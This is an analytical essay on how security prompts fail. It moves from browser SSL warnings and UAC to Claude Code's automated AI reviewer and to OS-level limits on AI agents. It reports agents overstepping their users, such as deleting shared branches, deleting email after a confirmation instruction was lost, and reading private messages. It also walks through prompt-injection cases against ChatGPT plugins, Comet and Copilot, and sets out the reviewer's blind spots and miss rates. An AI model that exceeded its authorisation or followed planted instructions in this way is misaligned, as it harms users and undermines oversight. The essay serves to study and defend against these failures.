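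In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argues that people who ignore security advice are often making a sensible choice. Everyone who follows the advice spends some effort on it every day, but it benefits only the few who would otherwise become victims. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year, and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. That averages six minutes per user a year, or about one second a day. Any precaution that takes each user longer than that uses more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

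Herley applies this to phishing. Experts advised people to inspect web addresses for signs of a fake site, which might take a minute a day, or 365 minutes a year. About 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year. If each victim lost ten hours, the average loss across all users was 2.2 minutes a year, so following the advice took about 164 times as much time as phishing did. Including financial losses did not change the conclusion, because US phishing losses came to about 33 cents per internet user a year and banks usually refunded them.

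Herley is most critical of SSL warnings. He found no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm, and concluded that practically all of them were false alarms. He thinks experts compare the effort of heeding a warning with the worst that could happen, while users compare it with what usually happens.

The browser figures partly fit this account. People obeyed the accurate malware and phishing warnings more often than the SSL warnings, which were often wrong. But Chrome's redesign nearly doubled obedience to SSL warnings without making them more accurate. The extra click needed to continue can hardly explain so large a change. Many people seem to have clicked the most prominent button instead of weighing whether the warning was worth obeying.

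Today's losses can also understate a precaution's value, because they leave out the attacks it deters. Herley notes that phishing sites almost never used faulty certificates, because attackers preferred an unencrypted page to the risk of a warning. If so, the warning was deterring one kind of attack, and its record of false alarms was partly a result of that deterrence. Attackers might have used faulty certificates more if browsers had dropped the warning.

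Averages can also hide people with much more to lose. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues mention Syrian internet users who saw SSL warnings during an alleged government attack on connections to Facebook, reported two years after Herley's paper. A dissident who clicked through could have risked prison, a much greater loss than ten hours of cleanup.

### When other people bear the harm

Herley's calculations include losses to users and banks, but not the damage that an infected computer does to strangers. Criminals use such computers to send spam or attack websites, often without slowing them enough for the owner to notice. Suppose that each infection in the earlier example also costs other people 90 hours. A precaution that prevented every infection would then be worth almost ten seconds of each user's day, but the user's own share of that benefit would be only one second. A user who refuses to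 spend five seconds a day on the precaution is therefore acting rationally, even though everyone would be better off if all users took it.

In *It's All About The Benjamins* (2011), Christin, Egelman and colleagues offered people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, money to download an unknown program and run it for an hour. The program was harmless, but participants couldn't know that. Of those who viewed the task, 22% ran the program for one cent and 43% for a dollar. About 70% of those who answered a later survey understood that running such programs was dangerous.

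Half of the downloads requested administrator rights, which triggered a UAC prompt on Vista and Windows 7. The prompt made no significant difference to whether people ran the program. They had already decided to run it for money, so asking them to confirm was unlikely to change their minds.

The results are consistent with people ignoring harm to others, but they don't establish that people do. Participants had clicked through a consent form for a university study, and workers on discussion forums had described the task as legitimate. Some participants probably thought nobody would be harmed.

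A prompt is poorly suited to preventing harm to strangers, because the person answering it has the least reason to refuse. The 2011 AutoRun update avoided this problem because it installed automatically for most computer owners.

### How much effort an override takes

None of the measurements in the table is more recent than 2013, so they describe particular designs and not today's rates.

| What the user must do | Example | Evidence on how many it stops |
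|---|---|---|
| Click once | Firefox malware warning | 93% of visits |
| | Chrome's old SSL warning | 30% of visits |
| | UAC prompt in Vista | 9% to 11% of requests |
| Click again | Copy of Firefox's SSL warning | 2% of people who had made the first click |
| Confirm in a separate dialog | Firefox's real SSL warning | About 15% of those who reached the dialog |
| Find a buried setting | Turning UAC off in Vista | Microsoft gave no figure |
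| Get an administrator's approval | UAC on an employee's limited account | Everyone who can't get approval |
| Nothing works | Chrome's SSL warning on certain sites | Everyone who stays in Chrome |

The number of clicks needed to pass a warning matters less than one might expect. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to pass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users continued about three times as often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make a single decision when they see a warning, and that further clicks rarely change it. A more complicated step changes that decision more often, perhaps because it gives people something new to consider.

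Burying an override probably stops many more people, though there is little direct evidence on how many. The history of Office supports this, since attackers returned to macros after Microsoft let users enable them with a single button instead of going through menus. But the people who get past a buried setting may not be the most careful. In Firefox, Linux users, who tend to be technically skilled, clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, even though Linux gives no special protection against phishing. A buried setting can also remove a restriction permanently, and frequent prompts give people a reason to look for it. Fathi acknowledges that some expert users had turned UAC off entirely.

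Requiring an administrator's approval works best if the administrator is someone other than the user. Employers could set UAC so that staff saw only a message that they couldn't make the change, and one parent liked that children had to ask for a password. But about 75% of computers outside large organisations had a single account with full administrator rights, so the person who wanted to install a program also approved it.

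A block with no override works without people having to pay attention to it, though they can still switch to another browser. Akhawe and Felt did not measure how many did. About 20% of Chrome's SSL warnings had no override, compared with 1% of Firefox's. If such a block is mistaken, legitimate users can't get past it. Browser makers let people past malware warnings for this reason, even though Google's malware list was rarely wrong.

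## What happened to permission prompts in AI coding tools?

Windows Vista users approved about nine in ten permission prompts, although they rarely saw more than a few in a session. AI coding tools can show dozens or even hundreds of prompts a day because they keep running commands. In August 2026, Anthropic turned these prompts off by default in Claude Code, its coding agent, for most individual and small-business customers. A second AI model reviews the agent's actions instead. In Anthropic's tests, this model caught far more dangerous commands than people did, but Anthropic also had commercial reasons to want fewer interruptions.

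### How Claude Code's default changed

When a developer asks Claude Code to fix a broken login page, it reads and edits files, then runs commands on the developer's computer to test the result. Commands can also delete a database or upload a company's code, so Claude Code originally asked for permission before running each command or making each change to a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described this default as "purposefully conservative" and acknowledged that it kept people from starting a large task and walking away.

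Users who wanted to leave the agent unattended could confine it to a restricted part of the computer, which took work to set up, or start it with an option called "dangerously skip permissions", which turned the prompts off. In March 2026, Anthropic added auto mode, which replaces the prompts with a second AI model that checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. Users had to turn it on, and Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments.

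| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did | Who reviews actions by default in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Offered auto mode as a preview on the Team plan | The user |
| 10 July | Made auto mode available to everyone | The user |
| 14 August | Made it the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans | A second model on those plans, the user elsewhere |
| 28 September | Extended the default to every plan | A second model |
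| 22 October | Announced the same default for most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans | A second model |

Anthropic expanded the auto mode preview in stages. It extended the preview to the cheaper Pro plan in May, according to its *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). In June, Anthropic (2026) offered auto mode to customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but they had to switch it on with a special setting. By July they no longer needed that setting, according to Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026).

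Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave users a week's notice of the change, and Hall's *PSA* (2026) confirmed that it took effect on August 14. Anthropic's announcement did not repeat the advice about isolated environments, though it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Users who had already chosen a default kept it, but Claude Code might ask them once whether to switch.

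People who keep the old prompts also regularly see an option to stop using them. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, when Claude Code asks about a command, one possible answer is now "Yes, and switch to auto mode". This answer approves one command and passes later ones to another check, whereas Office's "Enable Content" button simply ran the macro.

### What enterprise customers have now

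In August, Anthropic delayed the change by about six weeks for Enterprise customers, leaving the prompts on so that their administrators had time to review it. The new default took effect on every plan on 28 September, according to Anthropic's changelog. Administrators can choose a different default or turn auto mode off. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still have permission prompts on by default.

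The old default has lasted longer outside Claude Code. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, most new tasks on Enterprise plans still start in "Manually approve", according to *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. The exception is Cowork's Chrome side panel, where new tasks start with automated review. A separate setting, off by default, lets employees permanently approve a tool that changes data in another service.

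On 29 September, Anthropic extended the new auto mode default to some agents that a script launches with no user present, but it reversed the change on 16 October. These agents now refuse any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for that approval in advance. Anthropic gave no reason in the changelog, but the reversal shows that it did not seek to loosen every setting.

### How automated review works

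Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same program. The agent found branches on the shared server and tried to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Under auto mode, an action like this goes through several steps:

1. Claude Code applies any rules that the user or employer has written. A rule can allow a command, forbid it or require a person's approval. Auto mode suspends rules that are broad enough to let the agent run any code it likes.
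2. If no rule settles the matter, Claude Code allows actions that only read information and most edits inside the project folder. Deleting branches on a server is neither, so it goes to the reviewer.
3. The reviewer, a second Claude model, makes a quick yes-or-no decision. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
4. If the quick check objects, the reviewer reasons at greater length about whether the user authorised the action. Here it should find that the request was too vague to cover a permanent deletion from a shared server.
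5. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent learns why and looks for a safer method or asks the user.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Once the user approves an action, automated review resumes.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It also doesn't see the web pages and files the agent has read, so text planted in them can't reach it directly. A separate check scans that material and warns the agent about suspicious instructions. But the reviewer also lacks useful context. If the agent tries to cancel a computing job called abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

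A user can override most blocks by naming the exact action. For example, "clean up the repo" does not permit the agent to overwrite the history of a shared branch, but an explicit instruction to overwrite that branch does. The built-in rules make no such exception for sending private code or passwords to an outside destination. To do that, the user must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

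People can override even this prohibition. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, they can write their own list of absolute prohibitions, and the built-in rule disappears if they leave out the line that preserves it. An employer's ban on a particular command is firmer, because Claude Code applies it before the reviewer sees the action and employees can't lift it.

The rules have loosened in some ways and tightened in others. In March, the reviewer blocked the agent from sending changes straight to a project's main branch, the version that everyone builds on. By late November it allowed this by default, which is a small example of drift. Over the same period, Anthropic added many prohibitions, including one on disabling tests that guard security features.

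### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic's March tests show that reducing interruptions let more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the quick check alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%. Adding the longer reasoning step reduced this to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer missed. That share rose from 6.6% to 17% in 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and from 1.8% to 5.7% in 1,000 invented attempts to send out private data.

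In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly flagged the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up" proposed changes as permission to overwrite their history. Anthropic had not found a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It wrote that someone who carefully checks every action would arguably be worse off with auto mode.

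### How users treated the old prompts

Few users seem to have checked permission prompts very carefully. They approved 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's March figures and 97% according to its August figures, so the rejection rate fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, or Claude may have proposed fewer bad commands as the models improved.

As with Vista, a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, which suggests they will say no when a question is worth considering. But people can reject a plan because they want a different design, so the figure doesn't measure how well they notice danger.

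The data on overrides is better evidence that the prompts were failing. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. A rule allowing any Python program is much broader than it looks, because the agent can write a program that deletes files and then run it.

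Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either turned the prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for a command. These choices differ greatly, because someone who chooses "don't ask again" for a harmless test that runs every few minutes gives up little oversight. More worryingly, 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts off, so they already had almost no human check on individual actions when Anthropic made its change.

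### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic then directly compared people with the automated reviewer. It paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to take part in a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew that someone was evaluating them, but they didn't know what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did no harm, because only the text had changed.

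| | Reviewer blocked the command | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated reviewer caught 89%. Based on the two middle columns, they would together have caught 943, or 89.6%, if both had checked every command, so the testers would have added little.

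The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's performance stayed the same. That decline is what approval fatigue would produce. It is stronger evidence of fatigue than the 97% approval rate, because the testers should have refused every one of these commands.

The setting probably made people look less attentive than they are, as may also have happened in early laboratory studies of browser warnings. The testers had no code of their own to lose and were being paid to finish a task. Developers might be more careful when they see a command to delete their own database.

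The swapped command may also have been unusually easy for the reviewer to catch, because the reviewer looks for actions that don't match the user's request. Real mistakes are often closer to what the user asked for, and the reviewer missed 17% of those in March, compared with 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Still, these weaknesses are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the testers, who caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the reviewer, which caught 89%. Developers working on their own projects would have to catch them at more than six times the testers' rate to match the reviewer.

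### Real sessions and outside attacks

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review and where the user had agreed to share data. A model rated how serious any harm was, and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant actions such as deleting records from a company's live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

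Flagged sessions are not a random sample, so the comparison could be misleading. Suppose 63 in every 100,000 sessions caused serious harm, both with manual approval and in auto mode. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,625 of the auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though auto mode prevented nothing. Users also chose auto mode for themselves at that time, and they may have differed from those who kept the prompts. Anthropic could resolve some of this uncertainty by publishing the rate of harm across all sessions in each mode.

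Two outside organisations tested the reviewer's resistance to attacks. One of them, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer after seeing some of these attacks, and Apollo then tried others that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would normally do, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

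Anthropic commissioned the other test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt injections ten times each against Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Both tools had an automated reviewer and a mode that skipped most checks. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

| | With automated review | With most checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with recent Claude models | 0% | 0.09% on average |
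| Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Claude Code's impressive result is weak evidence about its reviewer, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without one. The Codex result is better evidence for automated review, which cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds. OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the comparison of the two companies may already have been out of date. The test also didn't include people approving prompts, so it can't show whether automated review resists prompt injection better than a person does.

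### Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot

Claude Code's rivals also offered ways to avoid permission prompts. OpenAI released the command-line version of Codex in April 2025, and by default it asked before every edit and command. By that autumn, the usual default let Codex work inside the project folder without asking, while the operating system restricted its access elsewhere. By July 2026, users could also choose Auto-review or remove most limits with Full Access.

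Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, asked before running commands unless users turned on a setting first called "YOLO mode" (short for "you only live once"). Users could list commands that still required approval, but in July 2025 security researchers showed how an agent could disguise a listed command, and Cursor then dropped the list. That October, Cursor began running many commands on Macs inside a restricted environment by default, so that it needed to ask less often.

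GitHub Copilot's agent also asked for permission by default and let users approve everything in advance. In August 2025, Microsoft, which owns GitHub, fixed a flaw that let planted text make the agent lift its own restriction by editing a project file to turn on this setting. Claude Code now prevents a project's settings files from turning on auto mode. In June 2026, GitHub let large customers prevent employees from skipping prompts (GitHub, *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*, 2026).

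Anthropic was therefore not the first of these companies to reduce prompting by default. These similar changes fit the prediction that vendors follow one another in loosening restrictions. However, Codex and Cursor put technical barriers around the agent when they reduced the prompts, and Anthropic added a reviewer. Companies competing only to remove friction would not have needed either safeguard.

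### Was the restriction worn away?

There is a good case that commercial pressure wore the restriction away. Claude Code's permission prompts were the default for about 18 months, and customers disliked them throughout. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, had started to build an automated reviewer before Anthropic released one. Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic also reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Longer sessions make the product more attractive and probably increase customer spending.

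Anthropic also compared automated review with its existing prompts, rather than with the best human check it could have designed. Its experiment changed both who made the decision and how often they had to make it. If the automated reviewer had flagged only the few risky actions for a person to check, that person might have caught far more than 13.6%. Some of Anthropic's customers still prefer human judgement for sensitive work. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, checks each action by hand when Claude works on systems that customers depend on.

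The case for replacing the prompts is that they were meant to prevent unwanted actions and were bad at it. Suppose agents attempt 100 dangerous commands, spread evenly across sessions. Before the change, 25 would occur in sessions with the prompts off. People would see the other 75 and, at the rate in the experiment, stop about 10. If automated review took over those 75 and caught 89%, it would stop about 67.

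On those figures, 90 dangerous commands would get through before the change and 33 after it. Agents that work longer may attempt more dangerous commands, but they would have to attempt about 2.7 times as many before the total damage increased. The gain would be larger if people who had turned off their prompts switched to auto mode. Anthropic designed auto mode partly for these users, though they can still skip the checks.

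The replacement argument is stronger for the typical user than for the careful minority, provided the experiment is even roughly right about real work. It also doesn't account for the possibility that the reviewer fails for many users at once. Inattentive people make different mistakes, but every copy of the reviewer has similar blind spots, so an attacker who learns to fool it could use the same method against many customers, much as criminals reused the "Enable Content" trick.

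Anthropic's approach also relies on people to set the agent's overall direction, which may be harder than the 39% rejection rate for plans suggests. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists to analyse data with an AI agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent favoured. The specialists chose that option 86% of the time, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they later explained their choices. Following the agent was not a mistake, since either option was reasonable, but the result casts doubt on how independently people would judge a plan the agent recommends.

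The staggered release could help test the two explanations. Between 14 August and 28 September, new sessions started with automated review on most plans and with human prompts on Enterprise plans. Anthropic could compare how the rate of serious harm changed in each group, counting all sessions and not just flagged ones. If harm fell where the default changed and stayed level elsewhere, that would support replacement. Large companies differ from individuals, so a better test would randomly assign the two defaults to developers working on their own projects and have outside researchers measure the harm. It should include a third group in which Claude Code asks developers for approval only when the reviewer flags an action.

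Anthropic's later decisions will also provide evidence. Customers notice every harmless action the reviewer blocks but may never notice a dangerous one it allows, so their complaints will mostly push Anthropic to loosen the rules. If Anthropic regularly publishes the miss rate and tightens the rules when it rises, despite the added interruptions, then the reviewer is doing the job the prompts were supposed to do. If the exceptions grow and Anthropic doesn't report the miss rate, outsiders will have good reason to think the restriction is weakening.

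## What limits remain on AI agents that use accounts, websites and files?

A coding agent does most of its work in one project folder, but agents that book travel, answer email or sort files use people's accounts and private documents. Their mistakes can therefore affect users' friends and colleagues too. The companies that make these agents started with fairly strict limits and have relaxed many of them. Since late 2025, Microsoft and Apple have added limits in the operating systems the agents run on.

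### ChatGPT plugins

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023, which connected it to other companies' services. Each company described what its service could do, and ChatGPT used that description to determine when to use the service. For example, someone who had asked for a recipe could have ChatGPT put the ingredients in an Instacart shopping basket. Zapier's plugin connected it to thousands of other services, including Gmail.

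OpenAI also supplied a plugin for browsing the web, which could fetch pages but not submit forms. OpenAI explained in its announcement that transactions would create more safety problems. Before the release, its testers had found ways to make plugins send fraudulent emails and get around safety restrictions.

Outside researchers soon found similar problems. In May 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger asked ChatGPT to summarise a web page containing planted instructions. ChatGPT followed them, using Zapier's plugin to fetch an email from the user's account and another plugin to send its contents to an outsider. Zapier then made its plugin ask for confirmation. Rehberger also showed that instructions on a page could make ChatGPT use a different plugin to make a programmer's private code public. OpenAI removed that plugin from its store in July.

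At first, users saw a confirmation step only if the plugin's developer had built one. OpenAI moved the step into ChatGPT itself in November 2023, when it introduced GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that could connect to outside services. By default, users could permanently approve requests that only fetched information, but had to approve any other request each time. A developer could label one of these other requests as harmless, which let users permanently approve it with an "Always allow" button.

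OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations in March 2024 and ended the remaining ones in April. It said GPTs could do everything plugins did and had proved much more popular. It did not give security as a reason, and users could still do almost everything plugins had allowed by using GPTs.

The limit on OpenAI's own browsing lasted longer. In January 2025, 22 months after the plugin announcement, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could fill in forms and click buttons on websites. Apps from other companies returned to ChatGPT that October. Expedia, one of the first plugin partners, was among the first to offer one. By then, nearly all of the capability had come back, though OpenAI now controlled more of the confirmation steps.

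### Limits on agents that browse

The table shows the limits that four companies described when they launched agents for using websites, and how those limits changed.

| Agent | Barred at launch | Supervision at launch | Confirmation at launch | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Project Mariner (December 2024) | Working outside the open tab | User keeps the tab open | Before purchases | Ran tasks in the background from May 2025; Chrome's version of January 2026 asks before purchases, social media posts and visits to some banking or medical sites |
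| OpenAI's Operator (January 2025) | Bank transfers and some high-stakes decisions | User watches on certain sites, such as email, and enters passwords | Before placing an order or sending an email | ChatGPT agent replaced it in 2025 with similar limits; by 2026, users could let ChatGPT take all actions in connected apps without asking |
| Perplexity's Comet (July 2025) | No category of site named | None required | Not mentioned in the launch announcement | In October 2025, Perplexity described confirmation before emails and orders |
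| Anthropic's Claude for Chrome (August 2025) | Financial, adult and pirated-content sites | User approves each site | Before buying, publishing or sharing personal data | In October 2026, Anthropic announced automated review as the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans |

None of these agents acts until someone gives it a task, so whether it is on by default matters less than who can use it. Companies quickly loosened their limits on access. Operator and Comet were first offered on plans costing $200 a month, and Anthropic first offered Claude for Chrome to 1,000 subscribers. Perplexity made Comet free to everyone within three months, and Anthropic opened its agent to all paying customers within four months.

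Confirmation before purchases has lasted better. People buy things much less often than they click links, so an extra question is a small nuisance, and a mistaken order leaves a customer angry and wanting a refund. People send emails more often than they buy things, and a mistaken email usually costs no money, which may be why both ChatGPT and Claude now let users skip approval for emails.

The limits on Perplexity's Comet browser became stricter over time. In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, showed that text hidden in a Reddit comment could make Comet look up the user's email address and read a login code from their inbox. Perplexity described its confirmation steps two months later. When Anthropic launched its own agent, it published evidence of the same weakness. Planted instructions succeeded in 23.6% of its tests without new safeguards and 11.2% with them,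 which helps explain why Anthropic started with so few users.

Websites can impose limits too. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 to stop Comet from shopping in customers' Amazon accounts, and complained that the agent did not identify itself. Amazon has a commercial reason to object, because an agent that goes straight to the checkout bypasses the advertisements Amazon sells.

### OpenClaw as a test of demand

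If restrictions drive customers away, some of them should end up at OpenClaw, a free program that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first released it under another name in November 2025. By default, it could run commands with full access to the computer when its owner gave it a task. According to its documentation, no setup was perfectly secure.

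By the end of January 2026, more than 100,000 people had starred OpenClaw on GitHub, the website where programmers share code. A star takes one click and does not show that someone uses a program or has given up another one. OpenClaw also needed an AI model to choose its actions, and many users paid Anthropic or OpenAI for one. These users had got around a vendor's limits while remaining its customers. OpenClaw is therefore good evidence that people wanted agents with fewer restrictions, but it does little to show that vendors lost revenue by keeping those restrictions.

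In February 2026, the security company Koi found 341 malicious add-ons among the 2,857 it checked in OpenClaw's public collection. Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, reported that OpenClaw had started deleting her email even though she had told it to confirm with her first. The instruction had been lost when the program condensed a long conversation. A limit enforced outside the agent would not have depended on that instruction staying in the conversation.

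OpenClaw has since gained enforced limits of this kind. Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents* reports that OpenClaw's creator approached Microsoft, and the two built a Windows app that lets the agent work freely within set boundaries. Meanwhile, large companies released agents that could reach much of a user's computer. Gruber (2026), in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*, names Meta's Muse, Grok Bot and Claude among them. OpenClaw's popularity may have encouraged these companies, but they were working on agents before it appeared.

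### Windows keeps its agent off by default

Microsoft announced in October 2025 that Copilot, its AI assistant, would be able to work on files stored on a Windows computer. The feature, Copilot Actions, clicks and types in programs as a person would. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), the feature would be off by default. Once it was turned on, the agent would have its own account and desktop, so that Windows could limit what it did and distinguish its actions from the user's.

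The switch that enables agents is several menus deep, and only an administrator can turn it on. But Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) explains that it then applies to everyone who uses the computer. One parent could therefore enable agents for everyone in the family who shares it.

Access to personal files caused the most argument. Microsoft promised in October that an agent could access only resources "you explicitly provide permission to". In the same announcement, it said that during the preview the agent would have access to folders such as Documents, Downloads, Desktop and Pictures, and would need authorisation only for anything else. Microsoft apparently regarded turning on the feature as permission for these folders. Critics doubted that someone who turned on one setting had knowingly agreed to share everything in them, especially as Microsoft warned that planted text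 could lead an agent to leak data or install malicious software.

In *Copilot on Windows* (2025), Microsoft announced on 17 November that the feature was reaching Windows Insiders, volunteers who test early versions. On 5 December, Microsoft updated its guide to describe a new consent step. By default, Windows now asks the user for permission when an agent requests files from any of six personal folders, and the user can allow access always, be asked every time or never allow it. Microsoft did not say that criticism had prompted the change, and it had promised in October to add more controls during the preview. The timing suggests that criticism may have sped up the change.

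The new choice is still fairly broad because it covers all six folders together. Someone who wants an agent to sort holiday pictures must also give it access to any tax returns in Documents, unless they move those files elsewhere. Agents can also use any program installed for all users of the computer, and any folder that all users can open.

The setting is still off by default in that December revision of the guide, but the restriction does not cover every agent in Windows. *Microsoft prometió un Windows 11 con menos IA* (Miranda, 2026) reports that the 2026 update to Windows 11 gives the Settings app an AI agent, which users cannot turn off. Microsoft also hasn't given up its larger plan. Its Windows chief, Pavan Davuluri, drew heavy criticism in November 2025 for calling Windows an "agentic OS". WinFuture's *Windows-Chef* (2026) reports that he now describes the idea differently but still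 wants people and agents to use Windows side by side, and that Microsoft is working on the underlying security before it changes what users see.

Part of that work is Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which confine an agent to the files and network addresses on an approved list. Microsoft's article *Microsoft Execution Containers* gives the example of an agent asked to update a website. The agent can edit the site's code and read the live server's settings, but if it tries to change those settings as a shortcut, Windows blocks the attempt. The agent cannot extend its own permissions because it does not control the list.

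MXC started as a preview in June 2026 and has since become generally available. The developer or an employer's administrator decides what goes on the list, so MXC gives companies a strong way to restrict an agent but does not require developers to restrict one.

### Apple's warning about Full Disk Access

Macs have a permission called Full Disk Access that lets an app read almost everything on the computer, including email, messages and browsing history. On 2 October 2026, Apple told developers that some of them were using it in ways that users did not fully understand. It promised new controls that would let users grant this access only through "very explicit user action", and warned that the risks would grow as AI agents became more capable. Apple gave no date or details for the controls (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*).

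Apple named no products, but Gruber and others thought it was responding to Muse. *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) describes the complaint that brought Muse to public attention. Jason Aten, a writer for the business magazine *Inc.*, reported that Muse had read and uploaded his private messages although he had declined to connect them. Meta replied that Muse needed both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages connection to do this. Jeff Johnson, a Mac developer, tried to reproduce the events and concluded that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point. If so, the permission worked as Apple designed it, and the problem was that even a technology writer had not realised what it allowed.

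Gruber thinks many people misjudge the permission because they expect a Mac to protect them as an iPhone does. On an iPhone, Muse cannot read users' email or iMessage conversations even if they agree to everything it asks for, because Apple offers no permission for that. Agreeing to everything on a Mac opens up nearly the whole disk. Gruber suspects that people blame Apple when an agent reads their messages, but had no figures on such complaints and asked Apple's shop staff to get in touch. The account fits the idea that platform owners restrict other companies' products partly because the owners suffer when those companies are careless.

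### The November controls

Apple released the new controls on 16 November in a test version of macOS 27.3. The table, based mainly on *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026), compares them with the old process.

| | Before macOS 27.3 | In the test version of macOS 27.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the app | Usually already on the list | User clicks "+" and finds the app on the disk |
| Default choice | None; one switch gives full access | "Choose Folders", which limits the app to certain folders |
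| Giving full access | Turn on the switch | Click "Bypass System Protections", then a red "OK" for each type of data, then "Turn On Full Disk Access"; enter a password; click "Modify Settings" |
| Afterwards | No special warning | A red stop sign stays beside the app in the settings |

Apple also split the permission that lets one app control others. Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, describes the old version as a single switch that let an app send email, record the screen and monitor the keyboard. Users can now give an agent control of Mail but not Messages, for example. Assistive technology, such as software for people who cannot use a mouse, has a separate setting.

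Apple's controls, like Chrome's redesigned SSL warning, make the safer choice prominent and the riskier one slower. Apple's design may work even better than Google's because its safer choice still lets people use the agent. Someone who wants help with a report can share one folder, while a Chrome user who heeded the warning could not see the page. But Apple has not published results, and people who install many such apps could get used to the red buttons.

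Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* that the changes apply only to new requests, so anyone who had already given Muse access to the whole disk does not have to reconsider. This keeps people from losing the use of apps they rely on, but it leaves out the users whose complaints probably led to the change. They may at least notice the new menu bar indicator that appears when one app is controlling another. Some testers already find it irritating because it appears even for tools that arrange their windows. Viticci (2026) mentions in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* a typed command that apparently turns it off.

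### What developers object to

Apple described Full Disk Access as a permission for backup apps. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, calls this "nonsense" because most of the apps he had given it to were not backup apps. They included a file manager, a newsreader, Apple's own image editor and an American football game from Apple's subscription service. A file manager could hardly work without seeing the user's files, which supports his argument, but it is hard to see why a game would need to read anyone's email, which supports Apple's.

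Tsai, who develops Mac software, has more practical objections. An app can't specify which folders it needs or check which ones the user has chosen. The developer has to write instructions for finding the right folders in the settings, and some users will choose the wrong ones and ask for help. There is also no way to give an app read-only access to files. Tsai would prefer that option as both a user and a developer, and it would suit an agent that only needs to answer questions about someone's documents.

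The control permission also confused Tsai, who points out in *System & App Protection Override* (2026) that two parts of the settings use the word "control" for different things. If an experienced developer can't tell what a permission covers, the warning may frighten ordinary users without informing them.

Apple lets developers of backup and assistive apps apply to keep the old process for new customers, and apps it already recognises keep it for now. Gruber had worried in October that Apple would go too far, but after seeing the controls he thought they gave people more control over their Macs. Viticci expects the controls to help agent makers, because people who do not trust Meta with a whole disk may be willing to share a folder. On this view, a well-designed restriction gets more people to use a product.

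### Can platform owners hold limits that agent makers drop?

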